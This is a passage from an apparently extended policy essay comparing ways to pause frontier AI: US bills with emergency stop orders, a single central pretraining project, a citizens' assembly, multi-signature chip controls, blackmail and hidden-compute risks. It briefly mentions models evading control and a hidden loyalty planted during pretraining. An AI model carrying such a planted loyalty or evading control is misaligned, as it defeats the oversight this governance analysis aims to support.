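| What can block a model | A government order | Lack of approval before release | Failure to meet federal standards, or a government order |
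| Limits on the growth of capabilities | No | No | The regulator could set them |

Under the MONITOR Act, an advanced model stays unreleased until the government approves it, so a slow or understaffed regulator delays everybody. The FRONTIER Act instead lets a model go ahead unless the government acts, so the same regulator would let dangerous models through. A deadline can turn the first kind of rule into the second. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a different framework, in which the government must evaluate models before release but can't block them. Developers may go ahead if the government misses the deadline. The evaluator's staff and tools limit how well such a review works.

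The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, which Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised, has the most detailed rules for ending a stop. According to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident would also have to involve help with certain weapons, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

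The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, and it would expire after 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger were too imminent. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Each order would state the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary would have to justify the order at an expedited hearing, and the developer could then go to court.

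These limits address much of what went wrong in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, where the appeals court took months to rule. The July text would also have made such orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would have barred officials from using export controls for this purpose, as they did in June 2026, though they might still have tried by giving a different reason.

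But the Secretary who issued the first order also makes each new finding. A determined administration could renew an order several times before the courts stopped it, and appeals would go to the same court that upheld the Pentagon's designation. Even without a renewal, a provisional order followed by a final one could keep a model off the market for 135 days. Leading developers are only about three months ahead of open-weight models, so one mistaken order could erase a developer's whole lead.

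The July definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal activity. The government could therefore stop a company's model as too dangerous while an agency kept using a similar one. Buterin's chips would make this kind of exemption difficult.

The independent verification organisations would be mainly responsible for detecting danger. Each developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would have to hire one, and the organisation would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary after concluding that a catastrophe was imminent. An attack as fast as the one on Hugging Face could finish within that time.

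The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, favours having the government set the aims and licensed verifiers compete to meet them. It argues that no developer wants a slow, expensive or incompetent verifier, and that the government could revoke the licence of one that did biased or shoddy work. But thorough verifiers are likely to be slower and more expensive than careless ones, so developers may prefer the careless ones. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that, with only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent.

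The SAFE AI Act would use government testers and would go furthest in other ways. Hashim and colleagues report that the regulator could require companies to keep capability growth within limits and maintain meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes the bill's emergency power as a targeted one for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

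That power would begin almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would start after 18 months. Until then, the Secretary could stop a model without most of the new evaluators and standards that would help tell a real emergency from a false alarm. In the voting example, this is like giving one member the power to act before lowering that member's error rate.

All three bills would let states keep stronger laws, which disperses some of the power to stop. A president who ignored a danger, perhaps to protect a friendly company, could not prevent California from restricting a model under its own law. But a cautious or self-interested state could also obstruct a model that every other government considered safe.

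None of the bills would let an American regulator stop a developer in China or recall published weights. They would work best on closed models from American companies, which are already under US jurisdiction.

### One project that trains and many companies that sell

Another design would let only one Western project carry out the largest pretraining runs. The project would assess the models for catastrophic risks and could train them further only as needed for its own safety work and research. More than five private companies would adapt the models, build products and compete to sell access. They would also check that each product was safe for its intended use.

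The project could pause pretraining without worrying that a Western competitor would overtake it. As long as the rules held, it could not charge the public monopoly prices or choose which customers got good AI. Outsiders would watch it closely, and it could not use its systems for political lobbying. The design does not stop foreign developers from racing, and nobody has shown that such limits would hold for a project with the best models.

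Much depends on whether the project gives the companies a model's weights or only access to it. If the companies have the weights, they could go on serving a model after the project had decided to withdraw it. A government could order them all to stop, but somebody would have to check that each one had complied. If the project keeps the weights on its own machines and sells only access, it can switch the model off in minutes, but it can also cut off a company that annoys it. A compromise might be to let the companies hold the weights of older models, so that they could keep serving customers if the project abused its position.

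Even then, the project would have the newest models to itself for a while, along with AI agents for research. A hidden loyalty planted during pretraining could also reach every product at once, and the companies might not find it when they adapted the model. Buying drones from three suppliers would give an army little protection if all three had started from the same weights.

AI could also keep improving after pretraining stopped, because models such as OpenAI's o3 gain much of their ability from later training. If the companies could do unlimited reinforcement learning, they could race one another while the central project was paused. Moving that training into the project would prevent this, but it would give the project more power and leave the companies little to compete on except price and service.

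### A citizens' assembly

Citizens could vote on a stop instead of officials or executives. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

Landemore and Tang see two linked stag hunts, one among the companies and another between the US and Chinese governments. They think both call for assurance rather than coercion by a world power. Each party needs a way to verify what the others are doing, and a witness everyone believes. Embedded evaluators could provide some of the verification, but a rival government has little reason to trust people the companies invited in, especially if those evaluators apply limits the companies wrote.

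Organisers usually choose a citizens' assembly by lottery, adjusting the draw so that the members resemble the population. The members hear from experts, discuss the evidence and vote. A lottery makes bribery harder because nobody knows in advance who will serve. Members who return to ordinary jobs also have less to gain from prolonging an emergency than permanent officials do. The organisers still have influence because they choose the experts and write the questions.

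A citizens' assembly could decide in advance what should trigger an AI pause, or whether to extend one after several months. It would be too slow to respond to an incident. Irish citizens discussed abortion over five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017, and the referendum that changed the constitution was held in May 2018. A smaller standing body could apply the assembly's rules quickly when an incident occurs.

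The companies would keep their models, and governments would keep their police and courts, so the assembly could stop AI only if a company or government acted on its decision. The decision might still make a stop easier for governments to accept. A Chinese official who couldn't agree to an American demand might agree to the same limit if it came from a body that included Chinese citizens.

Independence would be hard to achieve, however. If seats were allocated by population, an assembly of a hundred would have about 17 members from China and 4 from the United States. The US government would be unlikely to accept such an assembly's decisions as binding, and members from authoritarian countries might fear punishment if they voted against their governments. Assurance also fails if one government expects to gain more by winning the race than by a mutual pause, because it would use an honest report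 that its rival had paused as a chance to get ahead.

### Blackmail and hidden chips

Anyone who can stop AI can demand something in return for not stopping it. Suppose a week without industrial AI chips would cost the world $10 billion. A body that controlled one of Buterin's three signatures could demand $1 billion for signing, and everyone else would be better off paying, though they could then expect another demand.

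Requiring three votes out of five makes blackmail harder, because a blackmailer needs two accomplices and either could expose the plan. The all-or-nothing rule also helps, since a government that stopped everyone else's chips would stop its own too. But this deters only governments that have many chips. An international body has none, and a poor country with a vote might have very few.

Who can be blackmailed also depends on what happens when people fail to agree. Buterin's chips stop unless the bodies keep signing, so a body can threaten to withhold its signature. An order under the FRONTIER Act ends unless the Secretary renews it, which leaves developers less exposed to such threats. But if several governments had to renew the order, one of them could demand payment for agreeing to extend a stop that everyone needed. Requiring only a majority for renewal would reduce this danger without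 letting any one government extend the stop alone.

A state with its own chip factories could avoid the signature requirement by making chips without the secure component. It might also vote for an unnecessary stop, because a hidden data centre gives a greater advantage the more compute a stop removes elsewhere. If a country secretly held 1% of the world's compute and a stop removed 99% of the rest, that country would have about as much as everyone else combined.

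Belfield suggests putting pressure on such states through a Secure Chips Agreement. Countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency certified that they regulated frontier AI properly. Many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies worldwide, fewer than for the nuclear goods that governments already control, so a small group of exporting countries could enforce the agreement. Losing certification would cut off a country's future supply but leave its existing chips running. The agreement would have little effect on a country that could make good chips itself.

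Technical checks can't solve this problem alone. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on how rival states could verify each other's AI computing, acknowledges that the system it proposes could fail if a government and its companies built data centres that the inspectors didn't know about. The draft leaves chip tracking out of its design, describing it as a very important problem whose solution is probably more political than technical.

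### No trial at scale

Nobody has used any of these arrangements to stop frontier AI across several countries. The June order and the accidental attacks in July showed how quickly one party could switch off a closed model, but no one has tested whether rival governments would vote for a stop, obey it and later agree to end it.

The internet has a small precedent for regular signatures from several people. Since 2010 ICANN, which coordinates internet names, has held ceremonies, normally four times a year, to sign the keys that let computers check the top level of the address system. At least three of seven outside keyholders have to take part. In February 2020 a faulty safe delayed one ceremony by several days, but nothing failed because ICANN had prepared the signatures well in advance. At the next ceremony, when the pandemic made travel difficult, ICANN produced nine months of signatures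 instead of the usual three.

Those were sensible decisions for a system that everyone wants to keep running. The operators of AI chips would ask for similar reserves, so that a broken safe or a lost key couldn't shut down the world's data centres. But if chips held nine months of signatures, a stop would take nine months to take effect. Shorter reserves would let the bodies stop the chips sooner, but would also make accidental shutdowns more likely.

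A trial in a few data centres, with the signatures controlling only spare chips, would show governments whether the component worked, how often a body missed its deadline and how long the chips took to restart. It would be harder to test whether a government would let the signatures lapse when it was ahead in the race and its own army's chips would stop too.
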